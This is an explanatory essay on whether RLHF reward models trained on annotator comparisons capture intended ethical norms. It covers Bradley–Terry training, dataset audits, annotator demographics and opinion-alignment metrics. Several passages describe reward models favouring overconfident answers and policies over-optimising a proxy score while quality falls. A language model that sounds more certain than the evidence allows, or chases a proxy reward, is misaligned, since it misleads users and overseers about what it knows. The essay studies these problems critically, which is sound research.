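# Do Reward Models Trained on Annotator Judgements Encode the Intended Ethical Norms?

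## Reward models and the question of validity

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its score for that response. Developers train it on people's judgements about which responses are better. They then use its scores to train a second network, the policy, which is the language model that users will talk to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known with ChatGPT. Its appeal is that people can often recognise a good answer even when nobody can write down a rule for one.

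Developers now use RLHF alongside other methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition September 2026) places it within "post-training", the set of techniques that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum, developers can reward correctness directly. Programs cannot check candour or fairness in the same way, so developers still rely heavily on preference judgements for ethical norms. Lambert calls the resulting reward signal "at best a proxy objective". How good a proxy is it for an intended norm, meaning the ethical standard the designers would state without referring to the labels?

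### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in detail for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. The team hired about 40 contractors as annotators, the people who write, compare or rate responses. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that annotators had written to about 13,000 prompts. Annotators also ranked between four and nine machine-written responses to each prompt in a second dataset of 33,000. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. To save money, the team had most comparisons judged by only one annotator.

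The reward model started as a copy of the imitation-trained language model. The team removed its last layer, the part that picks the next word, and trained the network to output one number instead. A reward model therefore starts its training on comparisons with what its base model learned from ordinary text.

Training of the policy came last, on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this tends to end in over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, whose recipe InstructGPT follows, subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as:

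$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy's probability of writing that response, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model trained on, but it can't correct a score that was already wrong.

Suppose a designer wants honest answers, meaning answers that sound no more certain than the evidence allows. A user asks whether a certain supplement prevents colds, and trials have produced conflicting results. Response A states flatly that it does. Response B explains that the results conflict and that any effect is probably small. When annotators compare the two, 73% choose A.

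### What the loss contains

To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one response wins:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win. Training then adjusts the network to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

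$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid x)$$

For the supplement question, write $p$ for the probability that the network assigns to A winning. The average loss over the annotators is $-0.73 \ln p - 0.27 \ln(1-p)$, and it reaches its minimum at $p = 0.73$. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap gives

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.0$$

so a network free to fit this pair ends up scoring the overconfident answer about one point higher. Its loss there is 0.58, the lowest possible. A network that put the honest answer ahead by the same margin would have a loss of 1.04, and training would push it away from that position.

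The loss depends on the prompt, the two responses, the label and the network's parameters. It has no term for honesty or any other norm. If the designer replaced the sentence about honesty with "always sound certain" and the annotators' choices stayed the same, training would produce the same reward model. The norm can affect the scores only through those choices, which depend on how the annotators understood and applied it.

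The formula also determines only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so zero has no natural meaning. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero. Comparing two dishonest answers still produces a preferred one, and a positive score does not guarantee that a response is acceptable.

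The researchers who built these reward models were fairly careful about what the score meant. Christiano and colleagues treated it as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments", and they allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Stiennon and colleagues trained their model to predict the log odds that a summary is the better one "as judged by our labelers". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly distinguishes the network's approximation of human preferences from the true reward, which is unobserved.

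### How realistic the example is

The supplement question is invented, but some evidence supports the pattern. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an openly available reward model questions about capital cities, each paired with an opening phrase such as "I think it's". The model's scores averaged 4.03 for plain phrasings, 0.82 for phrasings with added certainty, and −1.86 for hedged phrasings. None of the phrases named a city, so the scores could not have depended on whether the doubt was warranted.

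The bias against hedging was much weaker in the preference datasets used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). The annotators seem to have penalized doubt without rewarding added certainty, which is why response A above is a plain statement that doesn't stress its certainty. In a separate experiment by the same team, people still treated plain statements as confident, relying on them nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. These counts of hedges don't separate warranted ones from needless ones, so the annotators may have been right to penalize some of them.

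*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which researchers attached different confidence ratings to identical responses. Reward models gave higher scores to the versions with higher stated confidence, whether the response was the good or the bad one of its pair. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Hosking and colleagues found that human preference scores overvalue assertiveness relative to factual accuracy.

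The error can also run the other way. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to reward epistemic humility. The instruction had an effect, but not quite the intended one, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged absurdly. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspect that annotators favoured hedging itself and that the reward model learned this preference.

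### Three claims that run together

The claim that a reward model "has learned human values" may mean that it predicts its annotators' judgements, that it predicts the judgements of people in general, or that it follows the intended norm. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a reward model when another is false.

Predicting the annotators is what the loss is for. The InstructGPT reward models picked the response that an annotator had preferred 72.4% of the time, when that annotator belonged to the groups that supplied the training labels. In the supplement example the prediction is perfect, though perfect here means only that the model puts the probability of A at exactly 0.73. It still guesses wrong for 27 annotators in every 100. (That 73% is the share choosing A, and shouldn't be confused with a rate of agreement. Two annotators drawn at random from such a split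 agree about 61% of the time.)

Finding out whether a reward model predicts people's judgements in general requires testing it on people whose judgements it was not trained on. Ouyang and colleagues began to do this by splitting their annotators into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy fell to 69.6%, a drop of less than three points. This is decent evidence that the models had not simply fitted the quirks of individuals, but weak evidence that they predict anyone else's judgements, because the fifth group came from the same small pool of contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The team acknowledged that they had aligned the system to "a specific group of people" and not to any broader notion of human values.

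Neither percentage shows whether the reward model follows the intended norm. If everyone on earth took the supplement survey and 73% again chose A, the model would predict the judgement of humanity as a whole and still score the dishonest answer higher. A reward model that did follow the honesty norm would rank B first and match only 27% of the labels on this question. Wherever annotators depart from the norm, measuring accuracy against their labels counts following the norm as a mistake.

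For some qualities, predicting what people in general prefer is nearly all anyone could ask of a reward model. If the aim is a summary that readers find useful, readers' choices come close to settling whether it succeeds. One could argue that this holds for every quality because there is no norm beyond what people prefer, but developers don't treat people's choices as final even in their own projects. During training, the InstructGPT annotators put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that this was what the team really cared about.

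Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier summarisation project, the annotators judged a different sort of quality from the one the researchers had in mind. The annotators thought the resulting summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. For their own project, Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the annotators' choices against their own. Annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The researchers could check the annotators' choices only because they had a view of what made a good summary that did not come from the labels.

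### How preferences came to stand for values

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the habit of treating choices as values through several largely unrelated fields. In philosophy, they start with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which taught that a decision must weigh the goods and evils at stake and their probability. Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures followed, then Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* in 1931, which they count as the first quantitative application of these ideas. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later proved that a numerical utility function can represent a person's preferences if they meet certain consistency conditions.

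RLHF takes its optimisation methods from control engineering. Richard Bellman's equations of the 1950s, and the reinforcement learning that grew from them, were designed to maximise a number in settings where the designer can usually say what success is, such as using the least energy. RLHF applies these methods to a function fitted to people's choices. Lambert and colleagues point out that most cost functions in engineering have an explicit optimum, while models of human preference do not.

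"Entangled Preferences" separates assumptions, which have some grounding in an academic literature, from presumptions, which are common practice. It counts the idea that pairwise preferences can serve as "a basis of human values" among the presumptions. Engineers had practical reasons to collect comparisons, because Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave them more easily than numerical scores. Researchers seem to have started treating those comparisons as values without much separate argument.

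Some writers in the literature that RLHF inherited dissented. Albert Hirschman observed that people have preferences about their own preferences, and an annotator who is swayed by a confident answer may well wish she weren't. Amartya Sen questioned how much a choice reveals about the preference behind it. The utility theorem doesn't resolve these concerns because it deals only with consistency, and a consistent taste for overconfident answers also has a utility function. Lambert and colleagues offer historical and conceptual arguments but no experiment, so they establish only that the premise lacks a defence. It could still be true for many tasks.

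### Reliability, validity and the places where a norm can be lost

In psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, the construct is what a measurement is supposed to measure, which here is conformity with the intended norm. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across occasions, wordings or raters. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. If the same annotators answered the supplement question again next month and 73% again chose A, the measurement would be reliable, even though it would be measuring something like assurance rather than conformity with the norm.

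Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these terms directly to RLHF. They argue that the usual pipeline rests on an unstated theory of measurement, in which annotators have a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the signal when annotators disagree. They think this theory holds fairly well when one response is plainly better than the other, but less well for abstract criteria. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable, and each can apply their own reading with complete consistency. Repeating the question would not expose these differences, so Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish what the answers measure before considering how to combine them.

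For the supplement question, the designer's norm could be lost at several points. The annotators might never see the sentence about honesty, or might see only an instruction to pick the better answer. Pharmacists might have chosen B, as might the same annotators if the form had asked which answer fits the evidence. If nearly all of them had chosen A, they might have agreed only because they share a weakness for a firm tone. Pooling turns 73 votes and 27 votes into one gap between two scores and discards whatever reason the 27 had. The network, which began as a language model, may give hedged answers lower scores for reasons that no annotator supplied. If the developers then test the reward model on fresh judgements from the same sort of annotator, it will pass because those judgements will also favour A.

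## What designers intend and what annotators are asked

The designer in the supplement example worked from one clear sentence about honesty. Real developers spread their aims over instructions, answers to annotators' questions and published documents, and leave some aims unstated. "The intended norm" might therefore mean a written rule, the verdicts the designers themselves would give on particular cases, what some public would endorse after thinking it over, or what is morally right. A reward model can match one of these and not another, so a developer who wants to test it has to decide which one to test for.

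Researchers often skip this decision. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the field, found that they use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what a system should align with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets. The last column of the table applies each to the user who asked whether a supplement prevents colds.

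### Six possible targets

| Target | What the system should do | A test in the supplement case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user literally tells it to do | Compare the reply with the wording of the request |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | Ask her whether the reply dealt with what she wanted to know |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Offer her fresh pairs of replies and record her choices |
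| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Show her the trials first, then let her choose |
| Interests | What is good for her | Follow her health and her spending |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Ask people who accept the honesty norm to apply it to the reply |

The targets can favour different responses even in this small case. If believing in the supplement makes the user feel better, the overconfident response A might serve her interests while breaking the honesty norm. She might also choose A on a first reading but B after seeing the trials.

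Reward model training comes closest to revealed preferences, and Gabriel gives several reasons not to treat these as authoritative. People choose things that harm them. They have preferences about how others should live, and some of these preferences are malicious. Deprived people may have learned to want very little, a point he takes from Amartya Sen. Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and an observer can learn little from people's behaviour about their preferences in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies.

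An annotator's choice is weaker evidence still, because she doesn't have to live with it. An annotator who picks response A, for example, won't be buying the supplement herself. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators, who had not written the prompts, might misread what the user wanted. They added that the instructions, who gave them and the fact that the work was paid all influenced the preferences they collected.

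Asking what people would choose if they were informed removes some of these errors, but somebody has to decide what counts as a correction, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Asking what is in people's interests also falls short, because a theft may be in the thief's interest even though he isn't entitled to commit it.

Gabriel favours values, which he describes roughly as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that this is too vague to work with, and instead defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". With that definition, a researcher can ask an annotator which criterion decided her choice. Her answer would distinguish an annotator who picked A because it sounded authoritative from one who wrongly believed that the trials supported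 it, but it wouldn't settle whether the criterion was a good one.

Gabriel argues that no amount of data about people could settle what is right, because people can be mistaken about it: "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". But he accepts that in practice developers can only align a system with somebody's beliefs about value. If so, nobody can directly test whether a reward model's scores match what is morally right. Developers can compare the scores with the considered beliefs of particular people, but they have to argue separately that those beliefs are sound.

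Deciding whose beliefs these should be is partly a political question. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) concludes that people need to agree on principles collectively to prevent some from imposing their views on the rest. A developer who claimed to follow the considered views of a public would have to say which public, and give its members information and time to think before asking them, rather than rely on a pool of contractors to compare replies.

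A written rule is easier to test, as long as people can agree on how it applies. A developer can recruit a reference panel to apply the rule to test cases, independently of the training annotators, and compare the panel's verdicts with the reward model's scores. The developer can also compare the scores with the designers' own verdicts, although designers may not follow their own rule consistently.

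Some researchers have hoped that the choice of norm could wait. Lambert and colleagues quote a 2018 claim by Leike and colleagues that reward modelling is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", given enough feedback. Gabriel doubts this, because a system that maximises a number fits moral theories that maximise something, such as utilitarianism, more easily than theories built on rights, which forbid some acts whatever the benefits. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) grants that reward functions may not be the best way to encode norms, but holds that they can encode any behaviour a developer wants. On this view, which of the six targets a reward function encodes depends on how developers learn it. For a reward model, that process starts with a labelling task.

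### Leaving the words to the workers

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early assistant. The published dataset is called HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless". The team's goal was "not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean", and it mostly let workers interpret the words as they saw fit. Workers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the other reply counted as the better one.

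The case for saying so little is reasonable. The team expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. A long rulebook could replace those intuitions with the researchers' attempt to write them down. The team also hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking.

When the team reviewed its workers, though, roughly 20 of them accounted for about 80% of the data. The team chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by how they judged replies. When the researchers later labelled some of the same comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. If the intended norm was the researchers' own verdicts, the data already failed to capture much of it, but if it was whatever the workers understood by "helpful",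 the disagreement isn't an error.

The workers did get one piece of ethical guidance, that "lying isn't helpful". But the researchers didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links. The reward model had a similar weakness. Anthropic researchers had earlier written comparisons to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the model scored the intended reply higher in 86% of them. The three cases in which it was wrong with high confidence were all failures of honesty. In one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the intended reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know, but the model gave a much higher score to a fluent explanation with several errors, including the claim that a candidate needs 250 electoral votes to win (the real number is 270). Bai and colleagues suggest that the model may have made these mistakes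 because people wrote the replies, whereas it had trained only on machine-written ones. That could well be part of the cause, and it is compatible with the weakness also coming from the workers' judgements.

Reward models also learned nearly opposite preferences from the two tasks. Those trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other quality. Red-teamers steered each conversation towards the worse reply, so the harmlessness data contained plenty of bad behaviour but fewer examples of handling a difficult request well. The team thought this was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior" and advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead.

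### Detailed instructions and screened annotators

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for annotators. Before hiring them, they also tested how well candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked replies and answered sensitive prompts. They scored flagging and ranking by agreement with their own labels. This moved the training target towards the designers' judgements, and the team acknowledged that it was aligning the system to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

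The team also found that annotators couldn't apply one of its norms. Annotators at first rated whether a reply was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text. A toxic sentence does damage in a public chatbot, but it may be useful to someone building a filter for toxic language. Annotators instead answered narrower questions, such as whether a reply denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. These are easier to answer, but they don't cover everything the original norm did, since Response A to the supplement question would pass both.

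Even careful instructions may not ask for what the designers most want. InstructGPT's researchers put helpfulness first in the training labels, although it was not their own top priority. They did so because any other order would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. Where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, the reward model learned from labels that put helpfulness first.

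Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite work by Parmar and colleagues on "instruction bias", in which the instructions from a dataset's creators influence annotators and may lead researchers to overestimate how well a model performs. If the same instructions shape both the training and test labels, a reward model can score well by learning a quirk of the instructions. A reference panel that works from the norm itself would be more likely to expose the quirk.

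### Constitutions and AI labels

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much longer statements of how their models should behave, called a constitution and a Model Spec respectively. These are better standards for a test than the word "harmless", since outsiders can check cases against them. But publishing a document doesn't show that it affected the labels, since annotators may never have read it or may have gone by their own sense of a good answer.

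An AI labeller can tie the labels more directly to what designers intend. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but took its harmlessness labels from a language model that compared replies using written principles. The harmlessness labels therefore no longer reflected crowdworkers' understanding of "harmless", though their understanding of "helpful" still shaped the result.

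*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the prompts its researchers gave an AI judge. For harmlessness, the judge must consider whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives sensitive advice "without modesty or care", then answer yes or no. For answers taken from Reddit, the judge must predict which of two answers readers would upvote, and the prompt includes a reminder that people often upvote what they find entertaining. Judging a response under a rule is a different task from predicting popular taste, so describing both simply as "AI feedback" would hide a large difference in target.

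The harmlessness prompt resembles a rubric, a list of criteria that a rater checks one by one. A rubric lets a developer see which part of a norm a response failed. But it has the same weakness as the narrower InstructGPT questions, because a response can meet every criterion and still do something the designers would object to.

Reversing a written rule should change an AI labeller's choices. Developers can easily check this by having it label the same pairs under both versions and counting how many labels flip. If the labeller picks response A under both versions, the rule isn't determining its choice.

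Passing this check would be necessary but not sufficient. A labeller might respond to the word "modesty" and still understand it differently from the people who wrote the rule, perhaps by rewarding needless hedging. It could also make that mistake on every pair, whereas human annotators would probably disagree with one another, which would give the developer some warning. The developer still needs human verdicts on some of the same cases to find out whether the labeller applies the rule as intended.

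It is harder to establish how far AI labels have replaced human ones. *Constitutional AI* shows that a developer can hand a whole category of ethical judgement to a model, but not that most developers have done so. The paper is from 2022, so it also can't show what share of the labels used to train today's assistants comes from models.

### What one dataset covers

Annotators' labels can teach a norm directly only if the data include cases to which it applies. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) addressed a related question in *Value Imprint* by classifying the values in HH-RLHF. To build a list of values, they searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value". They collected 2,361 articles, kept 120 that they considered relevant to AI, assigned each a main value and grouped these values into seven categories. Five researchers then read 6,501 items from the dataset and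 gave each the category that seemed dominant.

| Category | Items | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Information seeking (for immediate use) | 2,403 | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.1% |

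After several rounds of discussion and joint practice coding, all five researchers independently coded the same 200 items before the main coding began. They reached 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This is good evidence that people who have learned the scheme can apply it consistently, but not that outsiders would sort the items in the same way or that these are the right categories.

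The team then trained a classifier on the hand-coded items and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Justice and rights came last everywhere. In OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons they made up 0.04% of the data, or about eight items out of 19,578. Obi and colleagues argue that a reward model could hardly learn the full range of judgements about justice from so few examples. This is plausible for WebGPT, but they didn't train a reward model to find out. It's less clear for HH-RLHF, where 3.1% of roughly 169,000 comparisons would be more than 5,000. The classifier itself put the share at only 1.76%, which would still be nearly 3,000. (The gap between the two estimates is too wide to be sampling error if the hand-coded items were a random sample, as the team reports, so the classifier probably misses some cases.)

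The two-thirds of the dataset that may seem unrelated to ethics can still raise ethical problems. In one item under information seeking, a user asks for the closest place to get a flu vaccination. The assistant has no information about the user's location, yet names a clinic in Binghamton, New York, as the closest it could find. This is an honesty problem, which any factual question can raise, but honesty isn't one of the seven categories. Similarly, InstructGPT's annotators tagged only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts as requests for moral judgement. That suggests thin coverage of explicit moral questions, but it doesn't measure how often honesty or fairness was at stake.

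An audit of this kind can therefore show that a dataset barely covers a topic. If the dataset contained no questions about animal cruelty, a reward model's scores on that subject would have to come from its base model or from what it had learned on other subjects. But the audit can't show whether the annotators judged the cases well. In one item that the coders put under civility and tolerance, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the worker chose a reply that goes along with the request. The category describes the values at stake in the conversation, and the worker's choice went against them.

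The classifier's results support the same conclusion. It assigned wisdom and knowledge to 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights to 1.76% of both. The totals would have been almost the same if the workers had reversed every choice. This may be partly because the classifier read at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of each text. The chosen and rejected texts in a pair are identical up to the last reply, so in longer conversations the classifier probably never reached the part that differed.

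A more informative audit would look for pairs in which one response follows the norm and the other breaks it, and record which one the annotators chose. For honesty, these would be pairs like the two supplement answers. A developer who found that annotators picked the overconfident answer 73% of the time would know before training that the labels conflicted with the norm. The developer would still have to test the network to find out what it had learned from them.

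## How the choice of annotators changes the learned values

The 73% who preferred the overconfident supplement answer came from one imagined pool of annotators, and another pool might have chosen differently. The cleanest way to measure the pool's effect is to change the annotators, keep the rest of the procedure fixed and compare the resulting models. This is expensive because each group has to supply enough labels to train a model.

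Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came close to this design. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and showed each of them five exchanges between a user and a language model. All the prompts touched on gender. A model without safety filtering wrote the responses, and the team sometimes told it to answer as, for example, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Participants read definitions of toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, then rated each response for all five on a five-point scale.

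Men gave lower ratings than women for toxicity and stereotypical bias. For emotional awareness and sensitivity, conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals, and Black participants gave higher ratings than White participants. Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses "18% less toxic", but the figure is a change in odds. If half of women would rate a response above some point on the toxicity scale, their estimate implies that about 45% of otherwise similar men would. For emotional awareness, the same calculation gives 56% of conservatives if half of liberals would rate a response above a given point, and 59% of Black participants if half of White participants would.

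These differences are moderate, and some could be due to chance. The analysis estimated 70 group effects, so three or four would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold even if no real differences existed. Seven passed, most with p-values well below it. Of these, the weakest evidence is for the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness (p = 0.01), one of the contrasts the team then used for training.

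### Training on one group's labels

For each contrast, the team took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and trained a separate model on each set. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. None of it involved a separate reward model. The team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy straight from pairs of responses. DPO minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, but in place of a reward model's score it uses

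$$s(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

which measures how much more likely the policy has become to write a response than the model it started from. The policy in effect serves as its own reward model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that annotators' group membership can affect what a model learns from preferences, but only indirect evidence about the size of the effect in a reward model.

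GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored what the trained models wrote. Ali and colleagues report these differences, averaged over the seven models:

| Labels compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---:|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness (0 or 1) | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness (0 or 1) | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity (0 to 1) | −0.035 |

These differences are easier to judge against the overall effect of training. Training on all annotators' toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and the gap between using female and male annotators' labels is about a seventh of that. Training on all annotators' emotional awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, and the gap between using liberal and conservative annotators' labels is more than half of that.

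Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This can happen because DPO uses only the order of the responses, which doesn't change when a group rates everything higher by the same amount. The models must have learned from differences in which responses each group preferred. GPT-4o-mini assigned the models' scores, and two human experts who checked 50 responses agreed with it 85% of the time. But those experts may not share the conservative or Black participants' understanding of emotional awareness, so these groups could have taught the models a different idea of it rather than less of it.

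The design didn't control for everything other than race. Each participant rated five exchanges drawn at random, so the 138 Black participants could have covered at most 690 of the 1,761 exchanges, and the White and Black training sets probably contained partly different exchanges. Nearly half the participants lived in Germany, and the proportion may well have been higher in the White group. Repeating the training on seven models doesn't help with either problem if all seven learned from the same two sets of labels. A stronger study would have both groups rate the same exchanges. It would also draw several samples of annotators from each group, since one sample could be unusual and individuals don't always give the same rating twice.

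### PRISM

Most developers don't publish who supplied each label, which rules out even this sort of comparison. The PRISM Alignment Dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links each preference to the person who expressed it. More than 1,500 participants around the world talked to language models and rated the competing responses. They gave their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they cared about qualities such as creativity, factuality and safety.

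Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used this survey to check whether groups want different things from a language model. Stated preferences differed most by religion, location and ethnicity. Black and African participants, for example, tended to score creativity, diversity and personalisation higher. People don't always choose what they claim to care about, so the team ran the same tests on participants' ratings and choices of actual responses, and still found some variation for every attribute.

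PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, a weakness that the experiment by Ali and colleagues avoided. If one group mostly asks about abortion and another mostly asks for recipes, a reward model may predict the second group's choices better without sharing more of its values. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *EVALUESTEER* that PRISM also doesn't record the value or stylistic taste behind a choice. A researcher can see that a participant preferred one response, but not whether she chose it for what it recommended or for how warmly it was phrased.

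### Turning rewards into opinions

With data of this kind, researchers can audit finished reward models without knowing who labelled their training data. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on PRISM and on OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. One question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. Elle gave a reward model the question, the list of options and one of the options as the answer, and recorded the score. Repeating this for every option gives a set of scores, which Elle converted into shares that add up to one:

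$$P(\omega \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,\omega)}}{\sum_{c} e^{r(q,c)}}$$

Here $r(q,\omega)$ is the score for option $\omega$ as an answer to question $q$, and the sum runs over all the options. This function, called the softmax, reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two options. Elle treated the result as the reward model's distribution of opinion, and compared it with the distribution of answers in a group of people:

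$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( 1 - \frac{D(D_M(q), D_G(q))}{D^*} \right)$$

$D_M$ is the model's distribution and $D_G$ the group's, $D$ measures the distance between them, and $D^*$ is the largest possible distance. The average over all questions $Q$ is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no match. For OpinionQA, whose options have an order, Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For PRISM, Elle used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores order.

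Compared with all PRISM participants together, the models' scores ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models. The choice of model made more difference to the score than the choice of group. The softmax makes it hard to know whether Pythia shares people's opinions and Beaver doesn't.

The scale of the scores is a problem because reward models differ in how far apart they score responses, depending on how they were built and how decisive their training labels were. Doubling every score leaves the order of the options unchanged but makes the softmax distribution more uneven. To see how much this can matter in the supplement question, suppose 73% of the public prefers answer A, and compare five reward models that differ only in the gap between their scores for A and B. With two options, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the public's share for A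 and the model's.

| Score for A minus score for B | Share for A after the softmax | Alignment with the public |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.1 | 48% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.73 |

The last three models all agree with the majority, but their alignment ranges from 1.00 down to 0.73. A model with no preference scores 0.77, and one that slightly prefers the minority's answer scores higher than the model that strongly prefers the majority's. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the options may therefore have a high alignment score.

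Elle puts more weight on which groups a model matches best, because that order was more stable across models. On OpinionQA, the rank correlation between two models' orderings of the groups averaged 0.67, where 1 means identical orderings. Six of the models ordered the groups similarly, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.99, but UltraRM's ordering was essentially unrelated to theirs (−0.08 to 0.16). On PRISM, the correlations between models averaged only about 0.43.

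According to Elle, the six reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Very liberal and very conservative respondents both came near the bottom, although a model that leaned towards one side should match at least one of them fairly well. The pattern would be better explained if the models' distributions over the answer options were nearly flat. A flat distribution would match committed partisans poorly, because they probably give lopsided answers, and would better match groups whose answers spread evenly over the options. Buddhists and Hindus ranked lowest, but they are few in American surveys, and a small group's answers vary more by chance. Scoring an imaginary model that gives every option an equal share would easily test this explanation. If the groups ranked in a similar order for that model, the six models' rankings would be no evidence that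 they had learned anyone's values.

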